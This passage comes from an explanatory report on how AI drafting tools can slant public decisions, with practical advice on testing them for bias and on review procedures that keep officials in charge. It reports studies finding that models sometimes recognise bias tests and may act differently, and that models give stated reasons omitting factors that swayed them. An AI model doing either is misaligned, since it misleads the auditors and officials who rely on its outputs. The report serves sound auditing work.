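Officials could also give the advice less weight over time. Kentucky made risk scores mandatory in bail decisions, and over the following months the share of people released without having to post bail rose by 13 percentage points. By the start of 2016, more than half of that rise had disappeared as judges returned to their old habits, according to The Intercept (2020). Each bail decision concerns a new defendant, so a tool's influence can fade without leaving much behind, whereas a budget can carry earlier changes forward. If the weight started at 0.4 and halved every year, and officials recovered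 none of the gap, education's share would still settle at about 26.3%.

Real budgets change unevenly. *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets* (2009) reports that budgets in many Western democracies mostly change in small steps but occasionally make large jumps. A new government could undo ten years of small shifts in one vote, or it could use the resulting figure as its starting point without knowing how it came about.

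### The same slant in a hundred cities

Suppose 100 cities each divide a $50 million fund, and staff write the drafts. Each draft gives education a share about six percentage points higher or lower than a neutral draft would. If officials leave 40% of the error in the final budget, a typical city is off by 2.4 points. Across all 100 cities the errors mostly cancel, because the typical error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of independent errors. The average is off by only about 0.24 points, or $12 million out of $5 billion.

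Now suppose all 100 cities use a model whose drafts are two points too low. Each city is off by only 0.8 points, but the errors are all in the same direction, so they don't cancel, and education loses $40 million.

Most real cases lie somewhere between fully independent and fully shared errors. If *ρ* is the average correlation between the errors of any two of *N* forecasters, together they are worth about

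*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, so ten copies were worth about 1.4 independent forecasters. By the formula, even a thousand copies would be worth less than 1.5.

Using different vendors may reduce shared errors less than one would hope. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on 568 questions whose outcomes were known. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, whereas Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. At those correlations, three people would be equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5 independent forecasters, and the three models to about 1.2. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, examined 71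 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time for random picks. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies.

These comparisons depend on what counts as independent. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) reports that the estimated excess agreement can nearly disappear when the analyst makes different choices, such as using a different baseline. For instance, the one-third figure assumes that all wrong answers are equally tempting, but a good exam question usually has one wrong answer that attracts both people and models. The studies also measured only factual errors, so they don't show whether models agree on how much a city should spend on schools.

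Shared errors matter only if people adopt them. Spiro looked at 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after the release of ChatGPT. Forecasts moved toward the models' answers, but their general movement toward the truth explained this. The test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and the forecasters were considerably more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to follow the models' answers.

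### One hiring vendor and 156 employers

The best evidence from real decisions comes from hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026), a Stanford-led study, uses four years of records from pymetrics, a vendor that scores applicants on how they play online games. The records cover 4.2 million applications to 156 employers. For each position, pymetrics trained a model on the game results of at least 50 current employees. These models, which were not language models, did not recommend 41.8% of applications on average.

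Among people who applied to four positions, 10% were not recommended for any of them. If the four decisions had been independent, each with the average rejection rate, the figure would have been about 3%. This comparison is rough because rejection rates differ between positions, but Bommasani and colleagues used each position's own rate and also found more people rejected everywhere than chance would predict, however many applications they had sent. One reason is that pymetrics reused an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor set of results could count against someone at several employers.

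For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analyzed an earlier experiment that had sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms, which did not share a single screening vendor. In that experiment, about as many applicants were rejected everywhere as would be expected if the firms had decided independently. The researchers suggest that the excess in their own data may therefore be specific to screening by a single vendor. However, the earlier experiment used résumés designed to be equally appealing, whereas some real applicants are weaker than others and would be rejected repeatedly even with separate vendors. The researchers had no measure of applicants' quality and did not see the employers' final decisions. Their study is good evidence that the same people were screened out repeatedly, but it can't show how many of them deserved to pass or how much of the repetition the shared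 vendor caused.

A simulation offers limited evidence on whether applicant quality explains the rejections. The researchers had 495 of the vendor's models score 939 applicants. Every applicant was recommended by at least 52 models, so nobody was unsuitable for every position, at least by the vendor's own standard. But applicants would have had to apply to 25 positions to bring the share rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions had been independent.

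Pooling the records also hid differences by race. Under US guidelines, a group's selection rate warrants scrutiny when it is below 80% of the most selected group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. No group fell below that threshold when all positions were combined, but Black applicants did in 10.6% of the positions examined separately.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that the worry about exclusion is overstated. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people stay jobless whether or not the firms share an algorithm. The runner-up at one firm can also be the top remaining candidate at the next. In Kim and colleagues' simulated job market, when all employers used the same model, the favored candidates got several offers and could choose among them, so people who found jobs ended up with employers they liked better.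 Sending many applications also gave people less of an advantage.

A city's fund resembles this job market because its total is fixed, so whatever education loses goes to another service. A shared model can make the same service lose in every city, though it doesn't increase the total loss. Hedden and Raghavan concede that a single algorithm gives up the benefit of combining diverse judgments unless it is built from several algorithms, and they are unsure whether building it that way is practical.

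### Human drafters also have slants

The loss to education looks different when compared with a human draft, because human drafts are also slanted. Department heads pad their requests, consultants may recommend the kind of project they are paid to manage, and lobbyists give officials finished text. The purchasing employee in Bellingham already preferred his vendor before he used ChatGPT. Budgets based on last year's figures carried such slants forward long before language models existed.

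A consistent tool could well be an improvement for a single office. In the 100-city example, the human drafts put a typical city off by 2.4 points and the AI drafts by only 0.8. With human drafts, two schools with the same needs might get very different budgets because different analysts handled their requests. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove, since the outcomes depend directly on its rankings. A vendor might fix a slant with one update, whereas a hundred budget offices would each have to find and correct their own.

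People also push back against these shifts. Legislatures restore money, auditors question figures, and losing bidders can protest, as the disqualified Polish road bid shows. A court ruled against the mass cancellation of humanities grants. In the first calculation, the largest cut comes in the first year, when the head of education is most likely to notice and object. Such objections are one way officials can recover part of the gap each year. Objections work less well when the people who lose out can't see what happened. A department head knows last year's figure, but a job applicant rejected by five employers has no way of knowing that they all used the same vendor.

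There is some evidence that people absorb an AI system's bias more readily than a colleague's. When Glickman and Sharot's participants saw answers from other people instead of the AI system, their bias did not grow. But the comparison was uneven, because the AI system called about 65% of the arrays sad and the human partners only about 55%. Participants who believed the AI system's answers came from a person also became more biased, though less so than those who knew the source. The AI system's stronger bias and the AI label therefore both seem to have contributed to the increase in participants' bias.

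To compare human and AI drafts fairly, researchers would need to have both prepared from the same files and randomly assign them to officials who don't know which kind they have. Han and colleagues' fairness study is a useful template, since it gave each model run the same questions, in the same order, as one of the human participants. A budget version would have to measure the average lean of each kind of draft, how much drafts of the same case vary, and how much different offices' errors lean in the same direction. It should also run for several rounds, with each decision as the starting point for the next, and include the usual objections from department heads. If human drafts turned out to lean as far in the same direction in every city, education would lose no more money with AI drafts than with human ones.

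### What researchers have measured over time

No published study appears to have measured whether AI drafts changed a real institution's priorities over several years. It may be too early, since an office that began using AI drafts in 2025 has had time for only one or two annual budgets. Atkinson and O'Bryan (2026), in *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive*, ran an AI-text detector on about 3,000 public documents from ten US and Chinese sources. The detector flagged almost nothing from 2021, but by 2026 it flagged about 5% of the text in the US sources and 7% in the Chinese ones. Only four of the ten sources showed a statistically significant signal. The sample contained no dedicated budget documents, and detectors can miss text that people have reworked.

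The closest evidence concerns applicants for research money, not the officials who award it. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models*, studied abstracts submitted to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and National Institutes of Health (NIH). They estimated how much of each abstract a language model had modified and how similar the proposed project was to those the same agency had funded the year before. Abstracts with more AI use were closer to recently funded work, even among proposals by the same scientist. Among funded projects, those with high AI use were less distinctive than those with low use, by about five percentile points at NSF and four at NIH.

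A uniform AI writing style doesn't seem to explain this. When Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021, the abstracts' measured distinctiveness barely changed. In confidential records from two universities, NIH proposals with high AI use were about four percentage points more likely to get funding than those with low use, but NSF proposals showed no such difference.

At NIH, this year's awards become the comparison for next year's proposals, so even a small preference for familiar projects could build up. But the results are correlations, and scientists may use AI more often for conventional proposals. The measure also ranks each project against others from the same year, so the average rank would stay the same even if the agency's research as a whole had narrowed.

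## How to test an AI drafting tool for influence

An office can test its own tool without waiting for long-term studies. It can check whether the drafts are slanted by running the tool on old cases, which doesn't involve any officials. To find out whether slanted drafts change decisions, it has to compare what officials decide when they are given different drafts, or none. It needs both tests because a strong slant toward one supplier may not affect decisions if officials correct every draft, while a slight slant may affect them if nobody corrects it.

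### Changing one detail in old cases

A *counterfactual test* runs the same case many times with one irrelevant detail changed, to see whether the output changes. A city that wants to know whether its tool favors well-known suppliers could proceed like this:

1. Collect a few hundred past bids, in the form in which staff would give them to the tool.
2. Write down in advance which detail will change and which result counts, for example whether the draft recommends the bidder.
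3. Make two versions of each bid, one with a well-known supplier's name and one with an unknown name. Make a third that keeps the first name but rewords a few other phrases without changing their meaning.
4. Run every version several times in fresh sessions, with the system prompt and settings that staff use. If the tool sees several bids at once, shuffle their order.
5. Compare the results for the versions of each bid.

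Researchers have used this method on real files. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) took applications for teaching jobs in a large public school district, changed details such as the applicants' names, and found moderate race and gender disparities in the models' assessments. Because a model doesn't remember earlier sessions, testers can have it judge the same document as many times as they need. In *Prestige over merit* (2025), GPT-4o-mini reviewed one manuscript under different author names, fields and institutions, 50 times per combination for each prompt, producing 402,500 responses, far more than a human panel could write.

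The reworded version is necessary because models react to almost any change in a text. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When they paraphrased one sentence instead, it changed 14.1%, so the first figure is not evidence of gender bias. They also repeated an earlier study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. Only five of 120 tests showed a significantly larger effect than rewording did, though with 100 cases the tests could have missed small effects.

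The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose the city makes 1,300 pairs of drafts, and the two names get different recommendations in 195 of them. If the tool ignored names, each name would get the better recommendation in about half of the 195. If the well-known name gets it in 117 and the unknown one in 78, the well-known name has a net advantage of three percentage points across all 1,300 pairs. Chance would produce such an uneven split only about once in 200 tests.

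This comparison is called McNemar's test. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, applied it to seven models that screened job, loan and university applications. They found shifts of roughly two to six points for details such as gender, ethnicity and formal writing. They used another model to propose and edit the details, then discarded 42% of the proposals after checking whether the edits also changed something else. An office that lets a model write its test versions should check them for the same problem.

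The versions must also cover the same cases. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, had five models judge job applications, credit files and emergency-room cases. In one sample, rewording the instructions seemed to bias the models against Black applicants. But the Black names in that sample happened to be on weaker applications, and almost all of the gap disappeared once both groups had the same applications.

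Before trusting a result that shows no slant, the office should check that its test can detect one. It can do this by adding a line to the system prompt that tells the tool to secretly favor one supplier, then repeating the test. When Arcuschin and colleagues planted hidden biases this way, their method detected 85% of them. Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities directly in the rankings and reliably recovered the large ones, but not those as small as the effects under dispute.

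### How many drafts a test needs

A tool that recommends a bidder in 53% of drafts under one name and 50% under another has a slant similar in size to those Arcuschin and colleagues found. By convention, a test should detect a real difference 80% of the time and raise a false alarm at most 5% of the time when there is none. If the two rates are *p* and *q*, the number of independent drafts needed for each version is about

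*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*(1 − *p*) + *q*(1 − *q*)] / (*p* − *q*)²

where 1.96 corresponds to the 5% and 0.84 to the 80%. For 50% and 53%, *n* is about 4,400. The table gives rounded figures for other differences. The last column shows how long an office that makes 300 decisions a year would need to collect the same number of human decisions for both versions.

| Rates to tell apart | Drafts per version, one test | Drafts per version, one of 20 tests | Years of human decisions, one test |
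|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 380 | 730 | 2.5 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,600 | 3,000 | 11 |
| 50% and 53% | 4,400 | 8,300 | 29 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,000 | 75,000 | 260 |

A model can easily produce 8,800 drafts. At five cents each, they would cost $440, though long files cost more. Few offices could collect that many comparable human decisions.

An office will probably want to test more than one detail. If it tests 20 details that have no effect, each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which is why the samples in the third column are larger. The Benjamini–Hochberg correction is less strict and limits the expected share of false alarms among the reported findings. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) uses it to test hiring software.

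Comparing drafts in pairs reduces the number needed because it removes most of the variation between bids. If 15% of pairs give different answers, about 1,300 pairs are enough to detect the three-point difference. Running one bid 4,400 times would show only how the tool treats that bid, so it is better to run 200 bids 22 times each. Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests but had only 12 basic files per field, and they acknowledge that this limits how far their results generalize.

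### Why two careful tests can disagree

The format of a test can change its result. In *FairFund-Bench*, Lukk (2026) had 14 models evaluate requests for help with rent, medical bills and education. The models favored minority applicants when they rated requests one at a time, but placed some minority groups lower when they ranked requests side by side. In a task that resembles budgeting, they divided $10,000 among several applicants. When the requests differed only in the applicant's name, most models split the money equally and the racial gap was $36. When the requests also described different situations, the gap rose to $121. The stated cause of the need, such as a layoff or a drinking problem, affected the amounts far more than race or gender did.

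Vohra and Ravikiran looked for the same reversal between rating and ranking in hiring, lending and medical triage, and didn't find it. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained significant after correction. This doesn't fully contradict Lukk, because Vohra and Ravikiran let models declare ties. Their test could also have missed a ranking penalty as small as Lukk's in lending and triage. List order mattered about as much as any demographic detail. Being first in a list of four improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 positions on average.

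Vaccaro's anchoring test on models had 2,430 versions, which combined nine models, three system prompts, three anchor distances, three ways of presenting the anchor, five estimation questions and two rules for outliers. By reporting only some of them, a researcher could have supported almost any conclusion about anchoring in models. A vendor who says its tool passed a bias test may also have reported results selectively without meaning to, so a buyer should ask how many versions the vendor ran.

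Vaccaro recommends preregistration, which means publishing the exact prompts, model version, outcome and analysis before the test begins. The researcher should also disclose any earlier trial runs. Preregistration matters because runs are so cheap that someone can try many versions and report only one without leaving any trace. Vaccaro cites an objection from Horton and colleagues, who see little benefit in preregistering an experiment that costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. An office could list the three or four ways its staff actually use the tool, test them all and report every result. If the office tests only bid scores, it won't know whether the tool's rankings are fair.

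### Keeping a record of drafts and decisions

To learn what officials do with a draft, the office needs to log the prompt, system prompt, exact model version, settings, draft and final text for each case. Tests on old cases can't show this. Vaccaro advises researchers to keep complete inputs and outputs because a supplier may change a model without changing its name. Offices may need these records for their own tests even where no law requires them.

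An office can use the log to calculate an edit rate, the share of the draft's words that the official changed. A sudden drop is worth investigating. If reviewers changed 20% of the words in January and 2% in June, either the drafts have improved or the reviewers have stopped reading them closely. But the edit rate is a poor measure of influence, because an official can change $4 million to $5 million by editing one character, or rewrite every sentence and keep the $4 million. The log should therefore record amounts, scores and rankings separately from the prose.

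To calculate the weight of advice, the office needs the official's initial figure. It can add a field for this to the form and require the official to fill it in before the draft opens. This changes the process being measured, because an official who has committed to a figure may defend it, so the measured weight could be lower than in ordinary work.

### What an acceptance rate can't show

The rate at which officials accept an AI tool's drafts doesn't measure its influence, as a trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, shows. A formula recommended whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail, and researchers randomly decided whether the judge saw the recommendation. Figures in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) show that the judge's decision matched the recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which it was visible.

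The judge's decision matched the formula's recommendation in 75.5% of the cases in which the judge saw it and 69.9% of the cases in which it was hidden. Showing the recommendation therefore raised agreement by only 5.6 percentage points, with a margin of error of about four points either way, and it did not noticeably improve the judge's decisions. The judge and the formula agreed most of the time anyway, presumably because both considered the arrested person's criminal record. An office that keeps records only for visible recommendations could not tell how much of the 75.5% agreement was due to their influence.

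A low acceptance rate doesn't rule out influence either. In the $50 million fund example, the official moved partway toward the draft and education lost $1.2 million, but the log would record the draft as rejected.

### Withholding the draft at random

To measure the influence directly, an office can randomly assign its cases to three groups. In the first, officials see the draft before deciding, as they normally would. In the second, they record their own decision, then see the draft and may change their mind. In the third, the tool logs a draft that officials don't see, so the office can later compare it with their decision.

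The difference between the first and third groups is the total effect of using drafts. Comparing the first with the second shows whether it helps to decide before reading the draft. Neither comparison separates the effect of a slant in the draft from the effect of learning something useful from it. To separate them, the office would need two drafts with the same facts but different shares for education, as in the suggested adaptation of the mayors' experiment. It shouldn't run this test on live decisions, but it could use closed cases in a training exercise.

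A test needs a much smaller sample when officials decide amounts than when they make yes-or-no decisions. If the shares they give to education have a standard deviation of five percentage points, about 70 decisions per group are enough to detect a shift of 2.4 points. That is still more than one city's budget office could manage in a year, but several cities could ask their staff to divide the same fictional fund.

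A test that randomly assigns cases to be handled with or without an AI draft can understate the tool's influence. An official who has read a hundred drafts may begin to reason like them even on cases without one, which makes the two groups look more alike than they should. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 past trials had dealt with such changes in behavior. They show that assignment by case gives biased estimates when people trust a tool more over time, get tired of its alerts, or gradually learn which advice to follow.

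Wang and Baiocchi propose randomizing people instead. Some officials would always get drafts, some would never get them, and others would start or stop on different dates. This separates the effect of the first draft from the effect of getting used to drafts, and shows how well officials decide after they lose the tool. But the design needs many officials, and they developed it for yes-or-no recommendations from a model that stays the same during the trial. The problem may also be small in some offices. An earlier analysis of the Dane County trial found no sign that seeing recommendations had affected the judge's later cases, though it may have had too little data to detect an effect.

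An office that can't withhold drafts can replay a random sample of finished cases. A colleague who hasn't seen the draft decides each case again, and the model decides it alone. *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"* (2026) proposes a way to choose how many cases to replay for each comparison. In its clinical data, clinicians with AI assistance did better than clinicians alone but not better than the model alone. Comparing them only with unaided clinicians would have missed the second result. Budget decisions seldom have a correct answer, but a replay would still show how much the original decision differed from the one a colleague made without the draft.

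### Using a model to check the raters

An office can also use a model to examine decisions that people made. *The Personnel Records Scoring System* (Schulker, Williams and colleagues, 2024) describes such a tool, known as PReSS, which RAND, a US research organization, built for the Air Force. The researchers trained models on the text of officers' performance reports to predict promotions to lieutenant colonel and colonel, as well as scores from the boards that select officers for further education. Simple models that registered only which key terms a report contained were about as accurate as much more complex ones. The simple models are also easier to audit, because an analyst can see how much each term affects the prediction.

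In *Improving the Personnel Records Scoring System*, Hyde, Lim and colleagues (2025) extended the tool to enlisted personnel and added data from administrative records. They describe it as an objective benchmark for comparing raters' actual decisions, and recommend that the Air Force start using it for senior enlisted personnel and for officers from major to colonel.

Suppose the model gives each of 50 officers a 60% chance of promotion. A board that decided as past boards did would promote about 30 of them, give or take three or four. If this year's board promotes 20, something has probably changed. The cause might be a new AI summary of each officer's career, but it could also be fewer vacancies or new instructions to the board.

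The benchmark is objective only in that it treats every file the same way. It was trained on past boards' decisions, so a board that stopped rewarding an irrelevant phrase would look like an outlier. The model could also become less accurate if commanders start writing reports with AI and the key terms become more common. The Army's algorithm had a similar problem with the wording of reports on intelligence officers. A gap between the board and the benchmark is therefore a good reason to reread the files, but weak evidence that the board was wrong.

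### What the tests can miss

An AI tool's stated reasons can leave out factors that influenced its decision, so asking for them can't replace testing. In one of Arcuschin and colleagues' examples, Claude Sonnet 4 judged two loan applications that differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. It rejected one, citing the ratio of debt to income, and approved the other despite the same ratio, without mentioning religion in either case. Across 2,500 applications, it approved those from members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. The models that Betley and colleagues tested also often left such influences out of their answers. Grok 4.1 Fast often mentioned applicants' demographics and sometimes called them irrelevant, but such a denial doesn't establish that they had no effect.

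Models can also recognize a test, and may then behave differently. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had answered earlier and asked what the requests were for. When the candidates' files had been identical except for the name, the models called the request a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. They had also ranked all such candidates as equal, but they did the same when the candidates differed only in a hobby, so the ties may reflect the otherwise identical files rather than a response to being tested. When the files differed in quality, as real ones do, the models identified a fairness test only 2% of the time. That is another reason to use real cases and to avoid putting near-identical copies in the same prompt.

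A clean result applies only to the model version the office tested. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their models and found that none published enough information for outsiders to verify that the model it was serving was the one it had evaluated. The Chinese company DeepSeek released ten versions under the name "deepseek-chat" over 19 months. Six of the nine companies had terms of service that restricted benchmarking or could be read as restricting it, so an office should make sure its contract allows the tests.

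Changes of this kind can be cheap to detect. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online model services and recorded the probabilities of the first token of each answer. In just over four months they found 37 suspected unannounced changes, 34 of them in open models and none in the 19 services run by OpenAI. Monitoring one service this way costs about 14 cents a year, but it works only if the supplier reveals the probabilities, which 23% of the services on one large marketplace did. It also can't show what changed or whether the change matters. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) distinguishes detecting a change from governing it. An office could request a fixed model version where the supplier offers one, keep a standard set of old cases, and repeat the counterfactual test on them after every suspected change.

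Some slants can't be measured against a neutral baseline. A supplier's name should make no difference to a bid's score, so if changing the name consistently changes the score, the tool is slanted. But nobody can say what share of a city's money a neutral draft would give to education. Replacing "library" with "parks department" in a request doesn't help, because there may be good reasons to treat two different services differently. An office can still compare the tool's drafts with those of other models, with drafts by its own staff, and with the priorities its council has adopted. If one tool gives education 24% and three others give it between 27% and 29%, the office learns that 24% was one choice among several, though not which share is right.

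## Work procedures that keep the judgment with the official

An office that finds a slant can change the tool or how its staff use it. Changing how staff use it also helps against slants nobody has thought to test for. Many offices rely on human review, but often they only tell staff to read the draft carefully before approving it.

### Why telling people to be careful has little effect

Suppose the finance director has ten minutes for the half-page summary of the depot report. If she is told to review it carefully, she still has only ten minutes and doesn't know where to look. The summary reads smoothly, so she sees no reason to check the page about the drainage. More specific warnings also failed with the essay writers who used slanted autocomplete.

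People often don't check an AI system's suggestions, even with the evidence in front of them. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient with the most carbohydrates. A simulated AI system, which picked the right ingredient 75% of the time, offered suggestions with explanations, which people could check against the photo. When the system was wrong, people who were shown its suggestion straight away named the right ingredient in only 8% of their answers, compared with 49% for people working without AI.

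Longer training doesn't guarantee that people will catch an AI's errors either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports on 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases, and the doctors for whom ChatGPT's suggestions contained deliberate errors scored significantly lower than the others.

AI advice also seems to make people less willing to admit that they can't judge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), people answered "I don't know" 35% of the time without AI advice and 1% of the time with it. When people were paid for accuracy, the rate with advice was only 7%, but they overrode the advice more often and got more answers right. Motivation therefore helps somewhat, though an instruction on a form probably motivates people less than money does.

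### Deciding before reading the draft

An office can weaken anchoring by requiring officials to record their own figure and a sentence of reasoning before they open the draft. Buçinca and colleagues tested this along with two similar designs, a 30-second wait and a button that people had to click to see the suggestion. When the AI system's suggestion was wrong, the three designs together cut agreement with it from 64% to 48% and raised correct answers from 8% to 27%, well below the 49% people reached without AI. Accuracy across all questions did not change, because the AI system was usually right. Participants found the three designs more complex, and tended to give the lowest ratings to those that most reduced agreement with wrong suggestions.

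Professionals react similarly. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) had 19 veterinary radiologists look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. An AI tool marked a finding with a red triangle once its confidence reached 60%. Findings just below and just above that line should be about equally likely to be real, so a jump in the radiologists' answers at the line measures the triangle's influence. The jump was 24 percentage points for radiologists who saw the triangles from the start and 11 for those who gave their own answers before seeing them.

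Answering first did not take noticeably longer, though 19 people are too few to rule out a moderate delay. However, the radiologists who answered first revised only 5% of their answers that differed from the tool's, even though the tool was more accurate than they were. They also found the tool less useful. They seem to have anchored on their own answers instead of the tool's.

People with less expertise may give up a good first answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked 150 people in Spain to judge from witness statements whether defendants were guilty. A fictitious AI system gave the wrong assessment in one of three cases. In that case, 66% of those who judged before seeing the assessment were right, compared with 37% of those who had already seen it. But after the first group saw the assessment, the share who were right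 fell to 43%. Of the 74 people in that group, 10 adopted the system's verdict outright and 32 settled on a "medium" probability of guilt, much as the official in the earlier example moved from 30% to 27.6%. In a second experiment with 260 people, the advantage of judging first again disappeared once participants saw wrong advice.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found the same effect in a pathology task. Participants who had already made their own estimates moved them closer to the AI system's, whether or not the change was an improvement.

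An official's first judgment is therefore more useful if someone else also reads it. If the official wrote 30% and then approved 24%, a colleague can ask why. Agudo and colleagues recommend that an outside auditor or a committee examine such disagreements.

Most of these tasks had a right answer. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) tested one that didn't, asking people to decide how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to charity. Those who received advice stated a preference before discussing it with ChatGPT or another person. Neither kind of advice changed what people gave. The mayors in the city budget experiment also entered a first allocation, but they then changed it by several points. However, they were dividing a fictional city's money, and their chatbot had instructions to push one side.

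The order also matters because advice that arrives early can make people gather less information themselves, an effect that *Does AI Help or Harm?* (2026) analyzes mathematically. Suppose an analyst would pick the right contractor 50% of the time by guessing and 90% after a day's site visit, while the AI draft is right 75% of the time. The visit adds 40 percentage points without the draft but only 15 with it, so the analyst may reasonably skip the visit to save a day. The decision is then right 75% of the time instead of 90%.

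Judging a case before seeing the AI system's analysis can lower quality when the system is good. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors written case descriptions and a customized version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the model's analysis first scored 85% overall, and those who judged first scored 82%, a difference that was not significant. On final diagnoses and next steps, though, the doctors who saw the analysis first scored 8.9 points higher. Judging first added 57 seconds to cases that otherwise took about ten and a half minutes. That increase was not significant, but it rose to 92 seconds and became significant when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions.

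The doctors' diagnoses also anchored the model. In a sample of 58 cases, its supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor had entered them first, and 3% of the time when the model gave its analysis first. An office that wants a second opinion should keep the official's figure out of the prompt.

### Four ways of offering AI help

The main evidence that AI can reduce bias comes from an online trial in August 2025 with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States. The Behavioural Insights Team, a company that applies behavioral research to public policy, ran it and published the results in *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025). One group had no AI. A second could open a chatbot, based on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, if they wished. A third got AI advice by default, and a fourth got a chatbot with instructions to ask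 questions that encouraged reflection instead of giving answers. (The report is inconsistent about the third group. In one place the advice appeared automatically, and in another participants had to send the chatbot a message before they could answer.)

Each scenario had two versions that differed in a detail that should not have mattered:

- **Anchoring:** Participants saw a random number, 100 or 50,000, before they estimated how many babies are born in the United States each day.
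- **Sunk cost:** They had already paid either $300 or $30 for a hotel meeting room when a better one became available for free.
- **Outcome bias:** They played a taxi driver who had taken the more reliable route to the airport, and the passenger either caught or missed the flight.
- **Decoy:** They chose between a cheap online magazine subscription and a dearer one that included print. Half also saw a print-only subscription at the dearer price, which made the combined one look like a bargain.

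The table shows how much the irrelevant detail changed the answers. An asterisk marks a significant difference from the group without AI.

| | No AI | On request | Shown by default | Prompts reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchoring, gap between median estimates | 23,600 | 9,600* | 800* | 19,600 |
| Sunk cost, change in share keeping the hotel room | 29 points | 23 points | 16 points* | 24 points |
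| Outcome bias, change in share choosing the worse route | 32 points | 26 points | 10 points* | 25 points |
| Decoy, drop in share choosing the cheap subscription | 10 points | 18 points* | 30 points* | 17 points |
| Median time for the whole survey | 5 min 59 s | 7 min 20 s | 9 min 49 s | 9 min 48 s |
| Finished the survey | 94% | 83% | 70% | 65% |

These gaps are adjusted for age, income and similar factors. In the team's chart, the anchoring gap for the default group is about 2,000, still a small fraction of the gap without AI.

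The results for sunk cost and outcome bias are encouraging for budget offices, which often have to decide whether to continue a project that has already cost a lot or recently gone wrong. In the meeting room scenario, the chatbot told people that the library was the better choice regardless of what they had already spent. The same argument would apply to a failing software project.

The anchoring result is unlikely to carry over to budget decisions. With AI shown by default, the median estimate was roughly 8,800 after the low number and 9,700 after the high one, both close to the true figure of 9,900. Participants had probably just taken the chatbot's number. This works when that number is accurate, but no chatbot can determine education's correct share of a fund, so officials would be anchored to the chatbot's number instead.

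When the options included a decoy, the chatbot's advice made the bias worse. The chatbot could correctly explain that the print-only option pushes people toward the combined subscription, and then recommend that subscription as the most logical choice.

The chatbot that prompted reflection did not significantly reduce any of the four biases, although it took as much time as the one that gave answers. It made people's answers to two versions of a moral dilemma more consistent. When all the groups later answered new sunk-cost and decoy questions without AI, those who had used a chatbot did no better than the others.

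Many more people dropped out of the groups that had to use AI, and those who stayed differed from those who left. The Behavioural Insights Team calculated that, under worst-case assumptions about the dropouts, some of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. Staff can't opt out of a required procedure as participants can leave a study, but they may find ways around one that makes a task take more than 50% longer.

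### Facts without a recommendation, or several drafts

An office can also tell the tool to supply facts without a recommendation, which removes both the anchor and the default. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) discusses one version, "evaluative AI," in which the system offers evidence for and against each option and the person chooses. The official then has to write the recommendation, so the office saves less time than it hoped. The choice of facts can also still be slanted, as it was in the Job Offer task.

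The reflective chatbot has another drawback, because officials lose the information its answers would have contained. It therefore makes sense to decide question by question whether the tool should answer. It could estimate the depot's maintenance costs, which officials can eventually check against actual spending, but give no figure for education's share of the budget.

If officials still want complete drafts, they can ask for several with different priorities. One draft might put school repairs first and give education 32% of the fund, a second might put public safety first and give education 22%, and a third might build up reserves and give education 27%. The official then has to decide which priority comes first instead of approving a single draft by default. But someone has to read all three drafts, and the middle one may look like the safe choice whatever its merits. A poor third draft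 could also make one of the others look better than it is.

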